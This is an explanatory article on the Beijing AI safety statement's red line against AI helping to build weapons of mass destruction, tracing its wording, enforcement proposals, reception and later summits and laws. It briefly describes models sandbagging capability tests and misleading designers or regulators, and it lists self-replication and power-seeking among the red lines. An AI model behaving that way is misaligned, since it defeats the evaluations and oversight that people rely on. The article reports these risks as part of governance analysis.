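# The Beijing AI safety statement's red line on weapons of mass destruction

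## What the Beijing statement says about weapons

In March 2024, a group of mostly Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts signed the Beijing statement, a short declaration on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). It proposes five red lines, meaning limits that an AI system or its user must not cross, whatever the benefit. One covers weapons of mass destruction, which are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons (often shortened to CBRN). This red line is a single sentence, and it leaves open several questions that anyone applying it would first have to settle.

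### The meeting and the signatories

The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to IDAIS, four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. By 2026 the series had reached its fifth meeting, in London, where participants discussed cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

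The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI, a Chinese research institute. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a first day of technical and political discussion that ended in the statement. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI developer 01.AI. By the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the organisers did not name them.

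Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, put the number of signatories at 24, while IDAIS's website lists 25. Besides the four founders, they included Geoffrey Hinton, who is another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Several came from Chinese industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. No signatory's listed post is in biology, chemistry or arms control, although the sentence on weapons draws on all three fields.

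The statement does not bind its signatories, and no government is a party to it. AI Safety in China considered Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable signatories because they had not previously voiced much concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, but it added that signing did not commit their two companies to any concrete safety measures. The statement's two titles also differ a little in emphasis. The Chinese one translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines.

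### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with the Cold War, when, it says, cooperation between scientists and governments helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. It then gives a non-exhaustive list of limits. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines.

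The remaining limit, on weapons, appears under the heading "Assisting Weapon Development". The signatories wrote that AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" weapons of mass destruction. Their sentence ends with the words "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". In the other four cases the AI system does the harmful thing itself, whereas here, at least in the first half of the sentence, people do it with the system's help.

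### "Substantially increase the ability of actors to design"

The signatories wanted to limit what researchers call *uplift*, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the other means they already have. Any claim about uplift therefore needs a baseline for comparison, such as internet search, textbooks or an older AI model. The signatories gave no baseline and did not quantify "substantially".

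Both omissions matter. As an invented example, suppose a group with textbooks and a search engine has a 1% chance of arriving at a workable design, and an AI system raises this to 2%. That doubles the group's chances but adds only one percentage point, so two honest regulators could disagree about whether the increase is substantial. The choice of baseline can matter just as much. If testers compare each new model only with its predecessor, many small improvements could add up to a large increase in people's abilities without any one model crossing the line. If they compare each model with having no AI at all, the last model clearly crosses the line, and so perhaps does some weaker model that anyone can already download.

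AI companies have since written narrower versions for their own use. These are *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or halts release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied safeguards meant for a system that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The word "substantially" is as inexact here as it is in the Beijing statement, but Anthropic specified a kind of person and several stages of the work, which gives testers a starting point. OpenAI likewise worried about "novice uplift", which SiliconANGLE (2025) explained as enabling people with limited scientific knowledge to create lethal weapons.

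The Beijing signatories wrote "actors", which covers everyone from a lone individual to a state. Five months earlier, the first IDAIS statement had warned that AI might soon "help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Taken literally, the new wording would bar a government laboratory, American or Chinese, from using AI to design a much better nuclear warhead. The signatories did not say whether they meant to go that far.

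Such a broad word also makes uplift harder to define, because the same system can help one person a great deal and another not at all, and the clause does not specify whose ability counts. A chatbot that explains microbiology may greatly increase what a novice can do but teach a weapons scientist nothing, while a specialised program that proposes new proteins may be most useful to the scientist and of little use to the novice.

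The word "design" also limits the red line. Someone with a design still has to get the materials, make the agent or device, and deliver it. An AI system that coached a beginner through producing a well-known pathogen, correcting mistakes at the bench, would arguably not have helped to design anything. This is a realistic possibility. SiliconANGLE reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was worried about people replicating things that scientists already know well, rather than about AI creating weapons that nobody has seen before. The organisers of the Beijing meeting seem to have had more than design in mind, since FAR.AI's announcement describes the proposal as covering systems that "enable building" such weapons, which is broader than the literal text.

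The clause is strict in one respect, though, because it limits a system's effect on people's abilities, whatever its maker intended. Much of biology and chemistry is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve peaceful and harmful ends. A company that trained a model purely to speed up vaccine research would still cross the line if the model also made it much easier to design a pathogen. A model that never leaves the company's computers gives nobody outside any new ability, and the same might be true of a released model whose safeguards reliably blocked dangerous requests. However, the signatories wanted to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", so they apparently thought that a system could breach a red line before its release.

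### The two conventions

The rest of the clause relies on two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty has 189 member states. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or help anyone else make or acquire them. They also promise to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. The clause's limit on people's abilities is slightly at odds with that second promise because it has no exception for peaceful work.

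The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is similar in outline. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. They also may not assist "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty prohibits its members from doing, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections to verify compliance, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no such body.

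Both treaties bind states and apply to private offenders only through national law. Members of the BWC must take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on their territory. According to the OPCW, members of the CWC must criminalize certain prohibited conduct and set up a National Authority.

This makes "violate" an awkward verb, and the grammar is also ambiguous. The statement could mean that the AI system itself must not violate the conventions. Or "violate" could be parallel to "design", so that no AI system should substantially increase the ability of *actors* to violate them. Strictly, neither reading works in law, because an AI system is not a party to any treaty, and a terrorist who makes nerve gas breaks a national criminal law, not the convention. A sensible reader will take "violate" to mean "do what the conventions forbid".

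The two readings still differ in strictness and scope. If the AI system is the violator, "substantially" does not apply to this half of the sentence, and even slight help with a chemical weapon might be a breach, because both conventions forbid assisting anyone. If people are the violators, "substantially" applies to the whole sentence, so slight help is allowed. An AI agent that ordered chemicals and had a weapon made without any human asking for it would cross the line under the first reading, but perhaps not under the second, which covers only the help AI gives to people.

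The World Economic Forum (2025) later drew much the same distinction, between red lines on harmful uses of AI by humans and on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, but it did not place weapons clearly in either category. Citing the Beijing statement as a similar idea, it listed "enabling the development" of weapons of mass destruction among the things that an AI system must not do, alongside replicating itself without authorisation and breaking into computers. The word "assisting" in the heading of the Beijing clause suggests that the signatories were thinking mainly of AI helping people.

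On either reading, the reference to the conventions closes part of the gap that "design" leaves, because the treaties also cover production and acquisition, but it does so only for biological and chemical weapons. The signatories could cite no equivalent for nuclear weapons, since the nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five of them, including the United States and China, keep their arsenals while committing them to negotiate towards disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans them outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. For nuclear weapons, the clause therefore depends entirely on the word "design". Accepting the clause would mean that nuclear-armed states keep AI out of work they regard as lawful.

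### How the signatories wanted to enforce the line

Enforcing the red line on weapons starts with finding out what a model can do. Testers set it questions and tasks to learn how much help it could give. A model that recognised the test could deliberately give poor answers, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and its developer would then release it in the belief that it was harmless. The statement's red line on deception is meant to keep the tests meaningful by banning systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators, though "consistently" is about as vague as "substantially" in the red line on weapons. IDAIS devoted its 2025 meeting in Shanghai to AI deception.

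In an attached roadmap, the signatories wanted governments to start registering domestic AI models and training runs immediately if they exceeded certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which the signatories did not set. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Registration would let governments see which advanced systems exist within their borders and give them the means to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating.

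The signatories proposed to deal with countries that had lax rules through trade. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. A developer in a country that failed the audit might therefore be unable to sell its systems abroad. The audit would cover a country's regulations, so passing it would not by itself show that any particular model was safe. The signatories called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but they did not specify who would conduct the audit or bar a country from the market.

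The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. They suggested rigorous empirical tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as evidence. This standard is hard to meet for weapons, because a model that gives testers a thousand harmless answers might still give a dangerous one to a more skilful questioner. The signatories wanted the testing methods to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of a breach, so they recommended investment in automated evaluation and in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

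The first IDAIS statement already included parts of this programme and was in some ways tougher. It called for registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives of a model, and for any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. The Beijing statement includes neither demand.

The signatories kept one figure from the 2023 statement, asking AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both statements, but in a discussion published later in March 2024 he argued for at least 10 or 15%, AI Safety in China reported. He also pointed out that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95% of their research and development budgets on safety.

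## The case for the line and who has taken it up

The Beijing statement gives no reasons specific to weapons, so readers must assemble the case for its weapons clause from its general passages and from what the signatories and their allies said elsewhere. In outline, the argument is that AI could help someone cause a catastrophe that would cross borders, so even rival states have an interest in preventing it. On this argument, states have already outlawed biological and chemical weapons and cooperated during the Cold War, and they should agree on the limit before any AI system comes near it.

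### The supporters' argument

The signatories asserted the danger without arguing for it. In the text IDAIS published, they warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". That warning is about AI in general, and they did not estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack was or how many people it might kill.

They also took for granted that the harm would cross borders. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, supports this assumption by arguing that misuse of AI could set off a pandemic, against which a patchwork of national rules would be useless. This is convincing for a contagious pathogen but less so for nerve gas, which mostly harms people near the place of release. However, the AI models that could help someone make nerve gas do cross borders. Once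 a developer in one country publishes a model, people everywhere can download it, so a country with strict rules is still exposed to lax rules elsewhere.

The rest of the case depends on rival states sharing an interest in prevention. One signatory, Xue Lan, made this argument shortly after the meeting, in an interview on 19 March 2024 summarised by AI Safety in China. Xue is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and is influential in Chinese policy circles. He said that countries had "obvious common interests" in agreeing on safety bottom lines, and that these could become global rules, like those on civil aviation safety, while each country handled the everyday risks of AI itself. His main example was the fear of losing control of AI, but he also wanted to prevent extremist organisations from misusing it.

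The comparison with aviation works well for terrorism, since no government gains from a plane crash and hardly any would gain from a terrorist group obtaining a pathogen. However, the weapons clause covers all "actors", including states, and a state may well see an advantage in its own weapons research. Xue's argument therefore supports a narrower rule than the one he signed.

A common interest may also not be enough to produce restraint. A company that spends months testing its model can lose ground to a competitor that doesn't, and so can a country. Supporters of red lines call this a race to the bottom and cite it as one reason for an international agreement, because nobody loses ground by meeting a minimum standard that everyone has to meet.

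The next step in the argument is that the world has already decided that these weapons are unacceptable. The signatories mentioned the biological and chemical weapons conventions but left readers to draw the inference. Stuart Russell, one of the founders of IDAIS, later helped to explain why an accepted norm is useful. He and eight colleagues contributed to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which lists three properties of a good red line: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable, it is obviously unacceptable, and the rule applies everywhere. A ban on helping with biological or chemical weapons does well on the last two, because almost every state has joined the conventions, but badly on the first. Russell and the other contributors conceded that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, since whether advice is effective depends on the user's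 intent and prior knowledge.

The signatories offered the Cold War as their one historical argument that rivals can cooperate. The Soviet Union and the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. China and the United States were on better terms in March 2024 than those two countries had been, and Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November to start a dialogue on AI safety. The precedent is good evidence that enemies can sign such agreements, but weaker evidence that they will keep them.

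The signatories were most explicit about timing, asking for the tests to be ready in advance. Fines and prison sentences come after the harm is done, which is too late to prevent an epidemic. Supporters often compare AI with nuclear power, where the regulator decides how safe a plant must be before it can run, even if the industry does not yet know how to meet that standard. Bengio said that governments around the world should impose the red lines. On 24 March, Zhang Hongjiang told the China Development Forum, a meeting of Chinese officials and foreign experts, that governments and scientists would have to cooperate more closely to keep AI from crossing them.

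Two of the signatories, Xue and Zhang, support open-source AI, which outsiders can download and modify. This creates a difficulty, because a developer cannot recall an open-source model if someone discovers a dangerous ability after its release. Zhang wanted every future model to undergo safety certification, which would help if done before release. He also argued that openness makes models easier to check.

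### The reception in 2024

The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* gave the statement its most prominent early coverage, in March 2024. The newspaper led with bioweapons and cyberattacks, although the statement lists the red lines on self-replication and power-seeking first. It also reported that Chinese officials had attended the meeting, which it interpreted as "tacit official endorsement" of the meeting and its results. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part and reported "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and on red lines.

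The endorsement, if it was one, had little visible effect on what Chinese officials said in public. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum. According to AI Safety in China, he warned that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but his specific examples were fake information and leaks of private data, and he announced no new official position. Three days earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on regulating AI. The United States had proposed it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The non-binding resolution included provisions on testing AI systems and letting third parties report misuse.

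Later that year the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported growing evidence that China's leaders were aware of potentially catastrophic risks from AI. It described a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western views of the most advanced systems. This supports the argument from common interest but does not show that the Beijing meeting caused the change.

The clearest early use of the statement came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes AI Safety in China, told ministers that they urgently needed a consensus on international red lines. Tse cited the Beijing meeting as a model, along with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including China had adopted at the first such summit in November 2023. But Tse's examples from Beijing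 were deception and self-replication. Tse raised weapons-related risks separately, asking for an international scientific report on AI safety to extend its section on dual-use science from biology to chemistry.

### The Seoul wording

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. Its passage on weapons partly overlaps in subject with the Beijing clause but differs from it on nearly every point.

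| | Beijing, March 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | "actors", which includes states | "non-state actors" only |
| How much help | "substantially increase the ability" | "meaningfully assist" |
| Stage of the work | design | development, production, acquisition or use, and means of delivery |
| Weapons | all weapons of mass destruction | chemical and biological weapons |
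| Consequence | no AI system should do this | the ability "could pose severe risks" without suitable safeguards |

The ministers avoided two weaknesses of the Beijing clause. They covered the whole path from an idea to an attack, and they addressed only non-state actors, a threat governments share an interest in preventing. But they prohibited nothing, so under the Seoul wording a model that could guide a terrorist through making nerve gas would be acceptable if its developer had adequate safeguards against such requests. The ministers did agree to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit's final statement, in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

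The Seoul text does not refer to the Beijing statement, and the ministers probably took their wording from arms control. They cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery from non-state actors. There was some overlap in people, since Bengio chaired the scientific report that the ministers welcomed. The press may have made the two texts look closer than they were. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that governments would "set red lines", a phrase the ministers had not used.

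The countries that signed included the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea. Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreement.

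China also did not back the final document of a different summit in Seoul, on military AI, in September 2024. That document included the need to stop terrorist groups and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. ThePrint reported that China was among roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse it. China did not necessarily object to the passages on weapons. AI Safety in China had suggested earlier that year that Beijing generally prefers to work through the United Nations, which organised neither summit.

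### Similar limits in laws and frameworks

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To prevent this, it recommends tracing how people use AI systems. The framework is not binding, and its warning closely follows the wording of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Because that order came out more than four months before the Beijing meeting, the resemblance between the framework and the weapons clause is poor evidence that one influenced the other.

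Concordia AI is a more plausible link. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for AI developers with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model must not cross, and applies both to biological and chemical threats, among others. Concordia's chief executive had been urging governments to adopt red lines since at least the Seoul summit, and had named the Beijing meeting as an inspiration.

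The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), but helping to make weapons is not on the list. The EU deals with weapons in a code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess, among other dangers, whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and may not go ahead with a model if they find the risk unacceptable. The effect is close to that of the Beijing clause, except that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

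California's SB 53, also from 2025, is weaker in that respect. It counts expert-level help with creating or releasing such weapons as a catastrophic risk if the help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce this risk, but the law does not forbid them to release a model that poses it.

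The EU and California could have reached these positions without the Beijing statement. In October 2023 the G7 countries had already asked AI developers to examine whether their systems made it easier to build such weapons, including for non-state actors. The Beijing signatories went further by calling for a prohibition, and they won Chinese scientists' support for it. Most lawmakers have since taken up the concern but have not adopted the prohibition.

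### From a general red line to a ban on AI-made bioweapons

The idea of an outright prohibition survived mainly among scientists and campaigners. In July 2025, participants in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai called for global, verifiable red lines, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. On 22 September, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call's connection with the Beijing statement is well documented. Bengio and Hinton signed both, and an article promoting the campaign on the OECD's site cited IDAIS as part of a growing consensus. The article carries a disclaimer, and the OECD did not endorse it.

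The campaign named engineered pandemics first among the dangers that AI could make worse. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* reports that the campaign's examples of possible red lines included one on systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The signatories also argued from existing norms, pointing out that governments had agreed on treaties against nuclear testing and biological weapons, as Value the Markets' *AI's double-edged sword* reported. One signatory was Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, which verifies the ban on chemical weapons. He gave the campaign a kind of expertise that had been missing in Beijing.

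The article on the OECD's site also included a more precise version of the limit, under which an AI system should refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never give "an unauthorised user" detailed, actionable assistance. With the word "unauthorised" included, a vaccine laboratory with permission could do work that the Beijing clause, read strictly, might rule out.

In the same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, as Fluegel (2025) recounted for the Carnegie Endowment. He proposed AI as a remedy for the treaty's lack of inspections and did not propose limits on AI. Still, the speech showed that a government with little enthusiasm for regulating AI was willing to publicly support the treaty on which the weapons clause relies.

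The statement from the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. Its English text does not mention nuclear or chemical weapons or use the term "red line". The signatories argued that AI was both lowering the skill needed to cause harm and increasing the harm that a skilled person could cause. They asked states to recognise this as a common threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. The English text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news item on preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks.

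Their remedies were also more practical than those in the Beijing statement. Until broader defences mature, they wanted to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions. For models that anyone can download, they recommended removing hazardous biological material from the training data, though they admitted this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They wanted governments to be able to test for uplift among experts as well as beginners, and to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Unlike the Beijing clause, which limits what an AI system may make possible, most of these measures limit who can use the system and what a would-be attacker can buy, so they would be useful even if some models had already crossed the line.

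The London signatories were tougher on cyberattacks than on biology. For cyberattacks, they wanted legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. For biology, they asked only for graded oversight, similar to the safety levels used in biological laboratories. Under this system, the authorities would get early access to the riskiest models. The signatories justified acting early much as the Beijing signatories had, but added that preparation for AI-enabled cyberattacks had started too late and that some damage was likely.

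Company leaders were largely absent from the Beijing statement. In June 2026, however, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*.

On 23 September 2026 one of the three, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, took the idea to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he spoke by video and asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, arguing that every country could support such a ban. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists two further proposals: (1) systems that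 would let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments, and (2) common global standards for testing models, along with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

The ban is much narrower than the weapons clause. It leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and it covers how people use AI rather than what an AI system makes possible. On its own it would add little for members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which already prohibits making biological weapons by any means. The other two proposals would add more, because they would require someone to find out what a model can do before a terrorist does.

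The Beijing statement does not appear in news reports of the speech, and Amodei could have come up with the proposal without it. Bengio, who had signed the statement, also addressed the Council that day. He named catastrophic misuse as one of three threats that countries could deal with only by working together, and called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

The Council's members disagreed over any wider agreement. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards and promised to make the subject central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that concerns about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure".

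## The case that the line cannot be agreed or enforced

Kratsios was objecting to global governance of AI in general, but other objections concern weapons in particular. Some apply to any limit on how far AI may help people make weapons: rival states will not agree to it, nobody could check whether they complied, and medicine needs the same knowledge. Others are that the Beijing statement sets limits for AI systems but includes little about the people who use them, and that it is not binding.

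### Rival states will not agree

In August 2026, American researchers used AI to design new viruses meant to kill bacteria such as *E. coli*. Calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons grew louder, and James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed them as "disconnected from reality". Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, set three conditions for an agreement. Rival leaders must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must accept that it needs action. And few parties should take part, since each additional one makes agreement harder. Lewis would therefore keep the talks away from the United Nations and would not let company leaders join them as the equals of states.

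He thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. He also suspected that China might enter negotiations to slow American progress, and recalled that in conventional arms talks it had proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The Beijing signatories avoided that dispute by not specifying thresholds, but negotiators would have to specify them.

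Two summits that autumn test Lewis's view of China. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem before the first summit, held in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, President Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). His account of China's position does not fit The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted them.

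The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes this agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the same commitments from a White House fact sheet, which did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An attempt to make a pathogen with AI might well qualify as an incident, since the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. But neither government mentioned weapons of mass destruction in connection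 with the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports "no major breakthroughs" at the summit overall, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He did not connect the guardrails with weapons. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for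 continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention guardrails. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The leaders' most specific commitment, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how this would work. Even if both countries keep the promise, it covers only the decision to attack and would not stop a laboratory from using AI to design a pathogen.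 In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reached agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). But Trump did not link AI to weapons of mass destruction when he spoke of guardrails, and neither did Xi in the Chinese account.

So within a month China had proved more willing to talk than Lewis expected, and the two countries chose the small format he recommends. But he has been right so far on the larger question, because neither country has accepted any limit on what an AI system may make possible. Supporters of a red line can reply that arms control often starts with talks, before either side accepts limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami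 in mid-December.

Lewis also doubts that the threat is large enough to force an agreement. He writes that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. As evidence, he says they have almost never been used, except in "a salad bar" and "a subway car". The first refers to 1984, when a religious sect poisoned food at restaurants in Oregon and made more than 700 people ill. The second is presumably Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but that sect used sarin, a chemical weapon. Lewis omits Japan's use of plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

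Aum Shinrikyo is an awkward example for Lewis's argument. The sect had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin before it turned to sarin. Help from AI adds little if such weapons are as easy to make as Lewis believes. But if Aum's failure is typical, the difficulty of making them has protected the public, and AI could weaken that protection. The risk of infecting oneself also doesn't deter everyone equally. A government with a population to protect has more reason to fear it than a sect that expects the end of the world, and the risk hardly applies to anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

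### Nobody could verify compliance

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the line, each would want to know whether the other was keeping to it, because a country that obeyed while its rival cheated would be worse off than with no agreement. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Governments have been left to trade accusations that nobody can settle. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States denied. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal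 for an investigation, which only Russia and China voted for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. They could do this because nerve gas is stored in shells and tanks that they can count, and because companies must report their work with listed chemicals. But Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the inspecting body's investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons.

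Without a government's consent, outsiders can only guess. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 based on satellite images and a soil sample. He says the plant was suspected of making biological weapons, but the American government had alleged that it made a nerve gas ingredient, so the mistake involved chemical weapons, which are easier to detect than biological ones. He notes that equipment for biological work can serve peaceful or military purposes, and that early negotiators even considered restricting breweries.

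An AI model is in some ways easier to inspect than a chemical plant, since an inspector could copy the whole file of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. But nobody can yet read those numbers and say reliably what the model knows about pathogens, so an inspector would have to question the model instead. The result would depend on how good the questions were, and the other side would learn from them which weapons knowledge the inspector's government thought most dangerous. The developer would also be giving a rival country access to one of its most valuable possessions.

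Other things are easier to check. A digital fingerprint of a model's files can show that the model a company released is the one inspectors tested. Large training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity, so a government would struggle to hide all of these data centres. But counting chips shows only that someone may have trained a large model, not what the model can do. A small model trained only on biological data might be more dangerous than a large general-purpose one.

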